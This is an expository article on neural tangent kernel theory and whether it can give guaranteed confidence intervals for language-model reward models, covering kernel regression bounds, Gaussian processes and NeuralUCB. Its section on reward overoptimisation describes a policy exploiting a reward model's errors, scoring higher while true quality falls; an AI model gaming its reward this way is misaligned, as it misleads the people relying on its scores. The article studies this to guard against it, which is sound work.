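# Neural tangent kernel theory of uncertainty, and what it supports for language-model reward models

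## Infinitely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel and reward models

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly a training step on one input changes a neural network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, as a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide, the NTK approaches a fixed function that stays constant during training. A network in that limit behaves like kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts the label of a new input by weighting the labels of similar training inputs. Statisticians have long had formulas for bounding the error of kernel regression. These formulas interest people who build reward models, the language models that score other language models' answers, because a score with a trustworthy margin of error would be harder to exploit.

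The underlying question is how far a network's numerical output may be from the true value, and whether theory can give that distance before anyone has checked.

### Noise, limited data and intervals

Suppose a network trained on a few thousand labelled examples outputs 3.2 for a new input. The next label for that input may differ from 3.2 for two reasons. One is label noise. For example, two people often rate the same answer differently, and collecting more ratings does not make them agree. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Many functions fit the training labels equally well but differ on the new input, and more examples nearby would rule some of them out. NTK-based intervals concern the epistemic part, so "the truth" here means the value of the underlying function once the noise has averaged out.

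A 95% confidence interval is a range, such as 3.2 ± 0.5, computed by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time. The percentage is taken over repeated draws of fresh training data, with the true function held fixed. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A Bayesian credible interval is calculated differently. The calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might be true, updates it on the one observed data set, and gives a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. If the true function is drawn from that prior, 95% credible intervals have 95% coverage on average over such draws. If the prior is wrong, their coverage can be 60% or 99.9%, and the calculation doesn't show that the coverage is off.

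### From gradients to a kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all its weights and biases, and $\theta_0$ for the random values at which training starts. Near $\theta_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\phi(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

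The vector $\phi(x)$ has one entry per parameter, the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as that parameter changes. These are the gradient features. The approximation is linear in the parameters but can still be a very crooked function of $x$. The kernel is the inner product of two such vectors,

$$K(x,x')=\phi(x)^\top\phi(x'),$$

and for an actual network of finite width its name is the empirical NTK.

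Now train on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, using the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ becomes a differential equation for the parameters:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Multiplying both sides by $\phi(x)^\top$ turns it into an equation for the output on any input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set:

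$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Each training example changes the output on $x$ in proportion to the example's remaining error and to the kernel value between $x$ and the example's input. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) derive the same equation for an arbitrary network in *Kernels, Data & Physics*. It is exact when the gradients are taken at the current parameters. The linear approximation is introduced only when the gradients are frozen at their starting values.

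With frozen gradients the equation has an explicit solution. Collect the network's outputs on the training inputs in a vector $u_t$, the labels in $y$, and the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs in the kernel matrix $\mathbf K$. Then

$$u_t-y=e^{-\eta \mathbf K t}\,(u_0-y).$$

The part of the error that lies along an eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so directions with large eigenvalues converge fast and those with small eigenvalues slowly. If every eigenvalue is above zero, in other words if $\mathbf K$ is positive definite, the whole error eventually disappears, at a pace that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ limits. At the end of training the output on a new input is

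$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}(y-u_0),\qquad k(x)=\big(K(x,x_1),\dots,K(x,x_n)\big).$$

The terms in $f_0$ and $u_0$ come from the network's random initialisation. Cagnetta and colleagues describe removing them by starting with two identical copies of the network and using the difference between their outputs, which is initially zero for every input. This leaves $k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y$, which is kernel regression. Jacot and colleagues identify it with the limit of kernel ridge regression, which penalises complicated fits, as the penalty goes to zero. Without a penalty, the fitted function matches every training label exactly, including any noise in the labels.

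### What infinite width contributes

The derivation so far requires constant gradients, but not a wide network. In a real network, the gradients change as the parameters move, and they are random at initialisation because $\theta_0$ is random. Jacot and colleagues proved that both problems disappear in the infinite-width limit. At initialisation, the empirical NTK converges to a non-random kernel that depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of the starting weights. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the inner product sums contributions from many hidden units with independent random weights. The kernel then stays at that limit during training because individual weights hardly move.

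At initialisation, Jacot and colleagues' result requires only that the activation function have bounded slope, a condition that ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, meets. Their result on training also requires a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. They remark that this smoothness does not seem strictly necessary, but their proof uses it. The proof also takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, covered the ReLU case for networks with one hidden layer. For $m$ hidden units and a positive $\lambda_0$, they showed that with high probability the kernel matrix stays within order $1/\sqrt m$ of its limit, however long training lasts.

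In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compare deeper networks, whose hidden layers all have width $n$, with their linearisations. They also assume that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the limiting kernel matrix is positive, and they require a learning rate below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Under these conditions, the outputs of a network and its linearisation differ by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training.

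All these results depend on how the weights scale. Take the network with one hidden layer that Du and colleagues study:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot x).$$

Because of the factor in front, the derivative of the output with respect to any one weight vector $w_r$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so gradient descent shifts $w_r$ by about that much. The same factor multiplies the effect of this shift, so the output changes by an amount of order $1/m$. But gradient descent moves all $m$ units in directions that reduce the error, so their small changes add up to a change of order 1. The output can therefore reach the label while each weight stays close to its starting value.

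Huang and Deng (2026) review a different infinite-width limit, which physicists call mean-field, in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The output is scaled by $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, and the learning rate grows to compensate. The units then move an appreciable distance, specialise, and change the kernel during training. This feature learning happens even at infinite width, so width alone does not put a network in the kernel regime, where the gradients barely change during training.

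Finite networks can come close to the infinite-width limit under favorable conditions. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples, and found that the mean and spread of the outputs followed the analytic predictions throughout training. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification data set, and its outputs tracked those of its linear copy. Jacot and colleagues compared four-layer networks of width 500 and 10,000. After 200 training steps, the kernel of the narrower networks had visibly grown, while that of the wider ones had hardly changed. Lee and colleagues chose learning rates small enough for the continuous-time equations to apply, and for the smaller data sets they chose widths large enough to keep the error low. They also found that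 the gap between a network and its linear copy widens as the data set grows, so the width needed for a close match depends on the amount of data.

### Two inputs sixty degrees apart

The kernel has a simple closed form when we train only the first layer of the network above. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) analyse this case in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The output weights $a_r$ are fixed random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, the first-layer weights start as Gaussian draws, and every input has length 1.

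The gradient of the output with respect to $w_r$ is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ if the unit is active on $x$, meaning that $w_r\cdot x\ge 0$, and zero otherwise. In the inner product for two inputs the signs cancel, which leaves $x\cdot x'$ times the fraction of units that are active on both. A Gaussian weight vector points in a uniformly random direction, and the chance that it is within 90 degrees of two vectors an angle $\theta$ apart is $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$. (The symbol $\theta$ is an angle here, no longer the parameters.) As $m$ grows the fraction approaches this chance, and

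$$K(x,x')=\frac{\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)}{2\pi}.$$

For an input with itself the value is 0.5, since half the units are active. At 60 degrees the cosine is 1/2 and the chance of joint activity 1/3, so the value is 1/6. The kernel matrix for two training inputs 60 degrees apart is

$$\mathbf K=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/6\\1/6&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2/3 for the direction in which both outputs move together and 1/3 for the direction in which they move apart, so $\lambda_0=1/3$.

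The network's output starts at zero. If both labels are 1, the error decays as $e^{-2\eta t/3}$. If the labels are 1 and −1, it decays as $e^{-\eta t/3}$ and takes twice as long to reach any given level, because a training step on one input moves the other output away from its label. A new input halfway between the two training inputs, 30 degrees from each, has a kernel value of 0.361 with either one. Multiplying these values by $\mathbf K^{-1}$ gives a weight of 0.541 on each label. The trained network therefore outputs 1.08 for the new input if both labels are 1, 0.54 if they are 1 and 0, and exactly 0 if they are 1 and −1.

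This example also shows how large $m$ has to be. With 100 hidden units, the diagonal entries of the empirical kernel matrix have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the off-diagonal entry has a mean of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.024. With 10,000 units, both standard deviations are ten times smaller. Training barely changes these values if the weights stay close to their starting values. When both labels are 1, the linearised equations move each weight vector by at most $2.6/\sqrt m$, which is 0.26 for 100 units and 0.026 for 10,000. A unit can switch between active and inactive on an input only if $w_r\cdot x$ starts within that distance of zero. About a fifth of the units are that close in the small network, and about 2% in the large one. Since the kernel depends only on which units are active, it is nearly constant in the large network and only roughly constant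 in the small one. Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on 1,000 random points with random labels. In wider networks, fewer units switched and the weight vectors moved less.

### Gaussian processes and the size of a function

Kernel regression gives a prediction, but an error bar also requires an assumption about which functions could be true. There are two standard ways to make this assumption.

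A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. It is fully determined by a mean function and a kernel $K(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Conditioning on data has a closed form, which *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) sets out for several kinds of infinitely wide network. With a prior mean of zero and noise-free labels, the posterior mean at $x$ is $k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y$. The same formula gives the prediction of a trained infinitely wide network whose output started at zero, so plain gradient descent produces the posterior mean without an explicit Bayesian calculation. Conditioning also gives a posterior variance, which for a given kernel depends on where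 the training inputs lie and not on their labels. It is zero at the training inputs and grows with distance from them.

A wide network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is generally not the NTK. Jacot and colleagues compute this covariance from products of the units' activations, whereas the NTK uses products of gradients. In the two-point example, both kernels equal 0.5 when a point is paired with itself, but when the points are 60 degrees apart, the covariance between the untrained outputs is 0.30 and the NTK is 0.17. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) summarise the theory as giving the untrained network the NTK as its covariance. This conflicts with Jacot and colleagues' result and with Lee and colleagues' treatment, which keeps the two kernels separate. Using a Gaussian process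 with the NTK as covariance is therefore an assumption about the unknown true function, not a description of how randomly initialised networks vary.

The other way to restrict the truth is to bound its size, without assigning probabilities to functions. The size of a function of the form $\phi(x)^\top v$ is the length of the shortest vector $v$ that produces it. This is the function norm, which textbooks call the norm of the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Bounding it limits how fast the function can change, because the values at $x$ and $x'$ can differ by at most the norm times $\sqrt{K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')}$. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, the square root is 0.816, so a function with values 1 and −1 there must have a norm of at least 2/0.816, or 2.45. A function with the value 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.73.

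In general the simplest function that fits the labels $y$ has a squared norm of $y^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y$. In the linearised network that started from zero, this is also the squared distance that the parameters travel during training. Arora and colleagues proved that $\sqrt{2y^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y/n}$ bounds the error on new data for their two-layer networks if these are wide enough, up to smaller terms. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR, this measure clearly separated the real labels from random ones, so the norm reflects part of what makes a labelling learnable. In practice, however, an upper bound on the true function's norm has to be assumed, because the data can't provide one. If the labels are noise-free, the true function must also fit them, so its norm is at least as large as that of the simplest fit, and possibly much larger.

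The Bayesian and frequentist approaches lead to the same error bar but interpret it differently. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) explains that the posterior variance is an average squared error under the prior in Bayesian terms, and corresponds to a certain worst-case error in frequentist terms. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) states that, without noise, the posterior standard deviation at $x$ equals the largest error that kernel regression can make there when the true function has a norm of 1. Multiplying this standard deviation by a bound on the true function's norm gives the half-width of an interval around the prediction.

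### Reward models and overoptimisation

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its estimate of how good the response is. Developers usually make one from an existing language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer, which turns the last-layer embedding, a vector of some thousands of numbers that represents the text, into a score. The training data are comparisons: people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To connect picks with scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who proposed it for paired comparisons in 1952. Under it the probability that a person prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

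$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards mean a coin toss, a difference of 1 means a 73% preference, and a difference of 2 means 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the person made.

Training on comparisons differs from the regression above in two ways that affect any formula borrowed from it. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The output also has no numerical label to converge to. If $A$ beat $B$ in the only comparison available, the loss keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so unregularised training increases the difference forever, though more and more slowly. Lee and colleagues observed this behaviour with the cross-entropy loss, of which the Bradley–Terry loss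 is the two-way case. Late in training, some outputs kept growing, and the gap between a network and its linear copy became much worse if the two had already diverged. The closed-form end point for squared loss has no direct counterpart here unless the developer penalises the parameters or stops training early.

Developers then use the reward model to train a second language model, the policy. The policy writes responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards those that score highly. If this goes too far, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses, as people would judge it, falls. This is called reward overoptimisation. Selection alone explains part of the problem. Suppose 100 candidate responses are all equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The top-scoring candidate will then look about 2.5 units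 better than it is. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it also moves the policy towards kinds of text that no one compared when the reward model was trained. On such text, the reward model's errors may be larger and may all be in the same direction.

With reliable intervals, developers could reward the policy for the lower end of the interval instead of its centre, so that a high but uncertain score would bring little reward. They could also send the responses with the widest intervals to human raters. But intervals with 95% coverage on ordinary held-out responses still miss one time in twenty, and optimizing a policy for high scores will tend to favour responses whose scores are too high and whose intervals are too narrow. The intervals therefore have to hold on responses that the policy selected for their scores, which is a considerably stronger requirement than average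 coverage on data like the training set.

There are three main views on whether the NTK can supply such intervals. The most confident is that the theory guarantees them, because the error formulas of kernel regression provably apply to a network that is wide enough and has a positive definite kernel matrix. A more modest view is that the formula usefully estimates which predictions are less certain than others, but its overall scale has to be fitted to data. The sceptical view is that networks of the widths and depths used in practice do not behave as the kernel theory predicts, so arguments that assume they do are unsound. Wenger and colleagues support this view with experiments on training speed, uncertainty and continual learning.

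## How the kernel yields confidence intervals with a guarantee

The argument for guaranteed confidence intervals depends on two results. One bounds the error of kernel regression when the true function's norm is at most a known number. The other bounds the difference between the predictions of kernel regression and those of a wide trained network. Adding the two bounds gives an interval around the network's output.

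### Labels without noise

Suppose that the true function is $h(x)=\phi(x)^\top v$ for some vector $v$ of length at most $B$, and that the labels are its exact values at the training inputs. Kernel regression predicts a weighted sum of the labels with weights $w=\mathbf K^{-1}k(x)$. Since each label equals $\phi(x_i)^\top v$, the error at a new input is

$$h(x)-k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y=\Big(\phi(x)-\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\phi(x_i)\Big)^\top v .$$

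The sum is the closest that any combination of the training features comes to $\phi(x)$. The vector in brackets is therefore the part of $\phi(x)$ that is perpendicular to every training feature, and the training labels carry no information about $v$ in that direction. Its squared length is

$$\sigma^2(x)=K(x,x)-k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}k(x),$$

which is the posterior variance of the Gaussian process. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the error is at most $B\,\sigma(x)$. Nothing in this argument is random, and the bound holds for every function of norm $B$ or less. Without looking at the labels, nobody can safely use a smaller half-width, because some function of norm $B$ is zero at all the training inputs and equals $B\,\sigma(x)$ at $x$.

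In the earlier example, two training inputs are 60 degrees apart and a test input lies midway between them. The data reduce the variance at the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.109, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33. A test input pointing the opposite way is 150 degrees from both training inputs and has a kernel value of −0.072 with each. Its standard deviation is 0.70, barely below the 0.71 it would have without data. For $B=2$, the intervals have half-widths of 0.66 and 1.39. If both labels are 1, the intervals run from 0.42 to 1.74 at the midpoint and from −1.61 to 1.18 on the opposite side.

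The labels can narrow these intervals, because fitting them uses up part of the permitted norm. The squared norm of $h$ is the squared norm of the simplest fit, $y^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y$, plus the squared norm of whatever $h$ adds to that fit. We can therefore replace $B$ by $\sqrt{B^2-y^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y}$. When both labels are 1, the simplest fit has a squared norm of 3, which lowers the factor from 2 to 1 and halves both intervals. When the labels are 1 and −1, the simplest fit has a squared norm of 6, so no function with norm at most 2 fits them and $B=2$ must be wrong.

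### Noise and a penalty

To avoid fitting the noise in the labels, kernel ridge regression adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$, which changes the prediction to $k(x)^\top(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$ and the posterior variance to

$$\sigma_\lambda^2(x)=K(x,x)-k(x)^\top(\mathbf K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x).$$

The penalty biases the prediction, by at most $B\,\sigma_\lambda(x)$. The noise enters as a weighted sum, whose squared weights add up to at most $\sigma^2_\lambda(x)/\lambda$. Assume that the noise has mean zero and is $\nu$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\nu$. Any bounded noise satisfies this for some $\nu$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

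$$|h(x)-\hat h(x)|\le\Big(B+\nu\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\lambda}}\Big)\,\sigma_\lambda(x),$$

where $\hat h$ is the ridge prediction and the probability concerns only the noise.

Suppose the noise in the two-point example has $\nu=0.1$ and we want 95% confidence at the midpoint. With $\lambda=0.1$, the half-width is 1.14, compared with 0.66 without noise. The norm contributes 0.80 and the noise 0.34. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 increases the half-width to 1.33 because the stronger penalty causes more bias. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 increases it to 1.60 because the bound on the weights becomes loose, although the prediction is hardly noisier than before.

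The formula covers one test input at a time. To cover 10,000 inputs at once, we can replace $\delta$ by $\delta/10{,}000$, which raises $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ from 2.7 to 5.1. A more serious restriction is that the training inputs must be chosen independently of the noise in the labels. Suppose a learner stops sampling an option after a few unluckily low labels. It never collects the later labels that would have corrected the low estimate, so its estimates for such options are too low on average. The formula does not account for this bias.

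### NeuralUCB

Researchers on contextual bandits have worked on this difficulty for years. In each of $T$ rounds of a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees several options, each described by a vector called a context. The learner picks one option and receives a noisy reward for that option only. In news recommendation, a typical application, the options are articles and the rewards are clicks. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) proposed NeuralUCB in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*. The algorithm estimates each option's reward with a neural network and builds an interval around the estimate. It then picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end, called the upper confidence bound (UCB), so it tries both options with high estimated rewards and options whose estimates are uncertain.

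Let $g(x;\theta)$ be the gradient of the network's output at parameters $\theta$, and let $m$ be the width of each hidden layer. Each round has five steps.

1. For each option $x$, compute the upper end $f(x;\theta_{t-1})+\gamma_{t-1}\sqrt{g^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}g/m}$, where $g$ is the gradient at the current parameters.
2. Pick the option with the highest upper end and observe its reward.
3. Update the design matrix, $Z_t=Z_{t-1}+gg^\top/m$, which starts as $Z_0=\lambda I$.
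4. Retrain the network from its initial parameters $\theta_0$, with $J$ steps of gradient descent on the squared error plus a penalty of $\tfrac12 m\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$.
5. Recompute the confidence radius $\gamma_t$.

The square root in step 1 is a relative uncertainty score. The division by $m$ offsets a factor of $\sqrt m$ that Zhou and colleagues place in front of the network's output. Suppose that all the scaled gradients have length 1 and point in the same direction. After $n$ observations, the score in that direction is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$. With $\lambda=1$, it falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 observations, while the score in any perpendicular direction stays at 1. If the gradients stay at their initial values and the network is infinitely wide, the score equals the posterior standard deviation $\sigma_\lambda(x)$ divided by $\sqrt\lambda$.

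### Writing the true reward in terms of gradients

The kernel argument assumed that $h$ has the form $\phi(x)^\top v$. Zhou and colleagues assume only that $h$ lies between 0 and 1, and they obtain the linear form from the fact that the algorithm meets finitely many contexts. Let $N$ be the number of options over all rounds and $\mathbf H$ the NTK matrix for these $N$ contexts. If $\mathbf H$ is positive definite and the network is wide enough, the inner products of the scaled gradients are close to the entries of $\mathbf H$, and the $N$ gradients at $\theta_0$ are linearly independent. A linear function of $N$ independent vectors can take any $N$ values on them, so there is a $\theta^*$ with

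$$h(x^i)=g(x^i;\theta_0)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_0)\ \text{ for every context},\qquad \sqrt m\,\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathbf h^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf h}.$$

Here $\mathbf h$ lists the true rewards of the $N$ contexts. The right-hand side is $\sqrt2$ times the norm of the simplest function through these values. The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for a finite network's kernel matrix being smaller than $\mathbf H$ by at most half. Zhou and colleagues point out that $\theta^*$ is a device for the proof, not a set of true parameters.

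The theorem doesn't assume a form for $h$, but the algorithm needs a number $S$ at least as large as this right-hand side. If $h$ has a finite function norm under the NTK, then $\sqrt2$ times that norm is large enough, however many contexts there are. For an arbitrary function with values between 0 and 1, we know in advance only that $\sqrt{2N/\lambda_0}$ is large enough, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf H$. That number grows with the length of the run. So the theorem applies to any bounded reward function, but a function that changes abruptly between similar contexts will have very wide intervals.

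### The ellipsoid and its radius

Once the reward is linear in known features, a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved for linear bandits in 2011 applies. It concerns ridge regression on data that the learner gathers adaptively, choosing each input in the light of earlier rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true coefficients lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate in every round. For NeuralUCB the ellipsoid is

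$$(\theta^*-\theta_t)^\top Z_t\,(\theta^*-\theta_t)\le\gamma_t^2/m .$$

The ellipsoid is short in directions with many observations and long in directions with few. The largest value of $g^\top\theta$ over the ellipsoid exceeds the value at the centre by exactly $\gamma_t\sqrt{g^\top Z_t^{-1}g/m}$, which explains the form of the upper end in step 1.

Writing $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\varepsilon_3$ for three corrections that disappear as the width grows, $L$ for the depth of the network and $C$ for an unspecified constant, the radius is

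$$\gamma_t=\sqrt{1+\varepsilon_1}\left(\nu\sqrt{\ln\frac{\det Z_t}{\det\lambda I}+\varepsilon_2+2\ln\frac1\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S\right)+(\lambda+CtL)\left[(1-\eta m\lambda)^{J/2}\sqrt{\frac t\lambda}+\varepsilon_3\right].$$

The term with $\nu$ accounts for label noise. Unlike the formula for kernel ridge regression, it contains the logarithm of a determinant, which grows as data accumulate. The logarithm is there so that the guarantee still holds when the algorithm chooses inputs based on earlier rewards.

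The term $\sqrt\lambda\,S$ covers the bias from the penalty. Multiplying it by the score $\sigma_\lambda(x)/\sqrt\lambda$ gives $S\,\sigma_\lambda(x)$, the same product of norm and standard deviation as before.

The term with the exponent $J/2$ is the optimisation error. Gradient descent stops after $J$ steps, when the parameters have not quite reached the minimum of the penalised loss. Zhou and colleagues show that on the order of $TL/\lambda$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, bring this term below $\sqrt\lambda\,S$, and that this number of steps does not depend on the width.

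The corrections $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ account for the network's finite width. The algorithm builds $Z_t$ from current gradients, but the linear theorem requires the initial ones. The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ bound the effect of that difference. The term $\varepsilon_3$ bounds the distance between the trained parameters and the ridge solution in the linearised network. All three shrink like $m^{-1/6}$, apart from logarithms, so making them ten times smaller takes a network a million times wider. They also grow with powers of $t$. Some of this growth comes from slack in the proof. For example, the factor $\lambda+CtL$ bounds the largest eigenvalue of $Z_t$, but the square root of that eigenvalue would be enough.

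The ellipsoid constrains only the parameters. To bound the network's output, Zhou and colleagues also have to control its curvature and the change in its gradients between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_t$. The resulting errors are again of order $m^{-1/6}$ and enter the proof separately from $\gamma_t$. For a finite network, the guaranteed interval is therefore slightly wider than the algorithm's score times its radius.

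### Effective dimension

$Z_t$ has one row and one column for each parameter. A naive bound on its determinant grows with the number of parameters, which for networks with several hidden layers is of order $m^2$, and the proof needs a very large $m$. The intervals would then be useless. An identity for determinants avoids this problem. If $G$ is the matrix whose columns are the $N$ scaled gradients, then

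$$\det\big(I+GG^\top/\lambda\big)=\det\big(I+G^\top G/\lambda\big).$$

The matrix on the left has as many rows as the network has parameters, but the one on the right has only $N$, and in a wide network $G^\top G$ is close to $\mathbf H$. Parameter directions that no gradient points along contribute a factor of 1 to the determinant, so adding parameters does not by itself increase it. Zhou and colleagues express what remains as the effective dimension,

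$$\tilde d=\frac{\ln\det(I+\mathbf H/\lambda)}{\ln(1+N/\lambda)},$$

which counts, roughly, the directions in which the contexts differ appreciably as the kernel measures them.

With 10,000 contexts, each having a kernel value of 1 with itself, and $\lambda=1$, the effective dimension depends on how the contexts' features are spread. It is 7.5 if the features lie almost entirely in ten directions and spread evenly over them, and 753 if they are all perpendicular to each other. The noise term of the radius is at most about $9\nu$ in the first case and $83\nu$ in the second. The effective dimensions are the same for a network with a million parameters and one with a billion, as long as both are wide enough for the theorem.

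The main theorem bounds the regret, the total reward that the algorithm loses by not always picking the best option. When all the intervals hold, the upper end for the chosen option is at least the upper end for the best one, and hence at least the best option's true reward. The loss in a round is therefore no more than the full width of the chosen option's interval. Each choice also adds its own gradient to $Z_t$ and makes similar options less uncertain, and the squared scores (each capped at 1) sum to at most $2\ln(\det Z_T/\det\lambda I)$. With enough training steps, the result is

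$$R_T\le 3\sqrt{T\,(D+2)}\,\Big[\nu\sqrt{D+2+2\ln(1/\delta)}+3\sqrt\lambda\,S\Big]+1,\qquad D=\tilde d\,\ln(1+N/\lambda).$$

If $S$ is not too large, this grows like $\tilde d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round goes to zero when $\tilde d$ stays small.

Over short runs, the constants can make the regret bound too large to be informative. With four options per round, 10,000 contexts make 2,500 rounds, and the regret can't exceed 2,500 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. For features in ten directions, with $S=1$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 4,900, which is above that maximum. At 100,000 rounds it is about 40,000, well below the maximum of 100,000. For perpendicular features the bound never becomes informative, because $\tilde d$ grows almost in proportion to $N$.

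*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism formally. It shows that, under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, an adversary who fixes the contexts and the reward function in advance can make the regret bound for NeuralUCB grow at least linearly in $T$. The algorithm may do better than its bound. The intervals still contain the truth with the stated probability, but in the worst case they are too wide to help in choosing between actions.

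### The full list of assumptions

The guarantee for NeuralUCB requires all of the following.

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| The true reward lies between 0 and 1 | Limits the size of the labels and the loss in any one round |
| The noise is $\nu$-sub-Gaussian with mean zero, given everything that happened before | Makes the noise average out even though the algorithm chooses the inputs |
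| The NTK matrix of all $N$ contexts is positive definite | Lets a linear function of the initial gradients match any list of true rewards |
| Contexts have length 1 and their second half repeats the first; the initial weights form two mirrored halves with opposite signs in the last layer | Makes the untrained network output exactly zero |
| Training starts from $\theta_0$ and uses the squared loss, a small step size and a penalty $\lambda$ of at least 1 and at least $1/S^2$ | Keeps the parameters near $\theta_0$ and near the ridge solution |
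| $S$ is at least $\sqrt{2\,\mathbf h^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf h}$ | Puts $\theta^*$ inside the ellipsoid |
| The width exceeds a polynomial in $T$, $L$, the number of options per round, $1/\lambda$, $1/\lambda_0$, $1/S$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$ | Makes the finite-width errors negligible |

Doubling the contexts and mirroring the weights are both easy. Any context can be repeated and rescaled to length 1, and mirroring the weights serves the same purpose as training the difference between two identical copies of a network. The conditions on the kernel matrix, $S$ and the width are much harder to meet or check.

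The theorem also covers only contexts that do not depend on the random initial weights. Its proof shows that the initial gradients behave well on $N$ contexts by adding up small failure probabilities over them, which requires this independence. The guarantee therefore excludes contexts that someone constructs after studying the network, and a policy that learns to score highly on a reward model produces responses of this kind.

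### Comparing the network with kernel regression first

*Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) takes a more modular approach. It first bounds the gap between the trained network $f_{\rm NN}$ and kernel ridge regression with the NTK, $f_{\rm NTK}$. For any input on the unit sphere and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the two predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights, provided the network's width exceeds a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\lambda_0$, the number of training examples and $\ln(1/\delta)$. Other researchers had proved such a bound for ReLU networks, and this paper extends it to the smoother activation functions $\max(0,z)^s$ for any whole number $s$.

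An interval for kernel regression then becomes an interval for the network, because

$$|h(x)-f_{\rm NN}(x)|\le|h(x)-f_{\rm NTK}(x)|+|f_{\rm NTK}(x)-f_{\rm NN}(x)| .$$

In the two-point example with noise, a network whose predictions are within 0.01 of kernel regression's would have an interval half-width of 1.15 instead of 1.14. This is the clearest argument for the view that the theory guarantees intervals, because the statistics of kernel regression are well established and we can make the error the network adds as small as we like by using a wider network.

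The interval that Salgia and colleagues state has a half-width of $\beta_t\hat\sigma_t(x)$ plus a remainder that disappears with width. Here $\hat\sigma_t$ is the same kind of score as in NeuralUCB, but with the gradients at the initial parameters. The radius is

$$\beta_t=S+2\nu\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}+\text{optimisation error}+\text{finite-width error},$$

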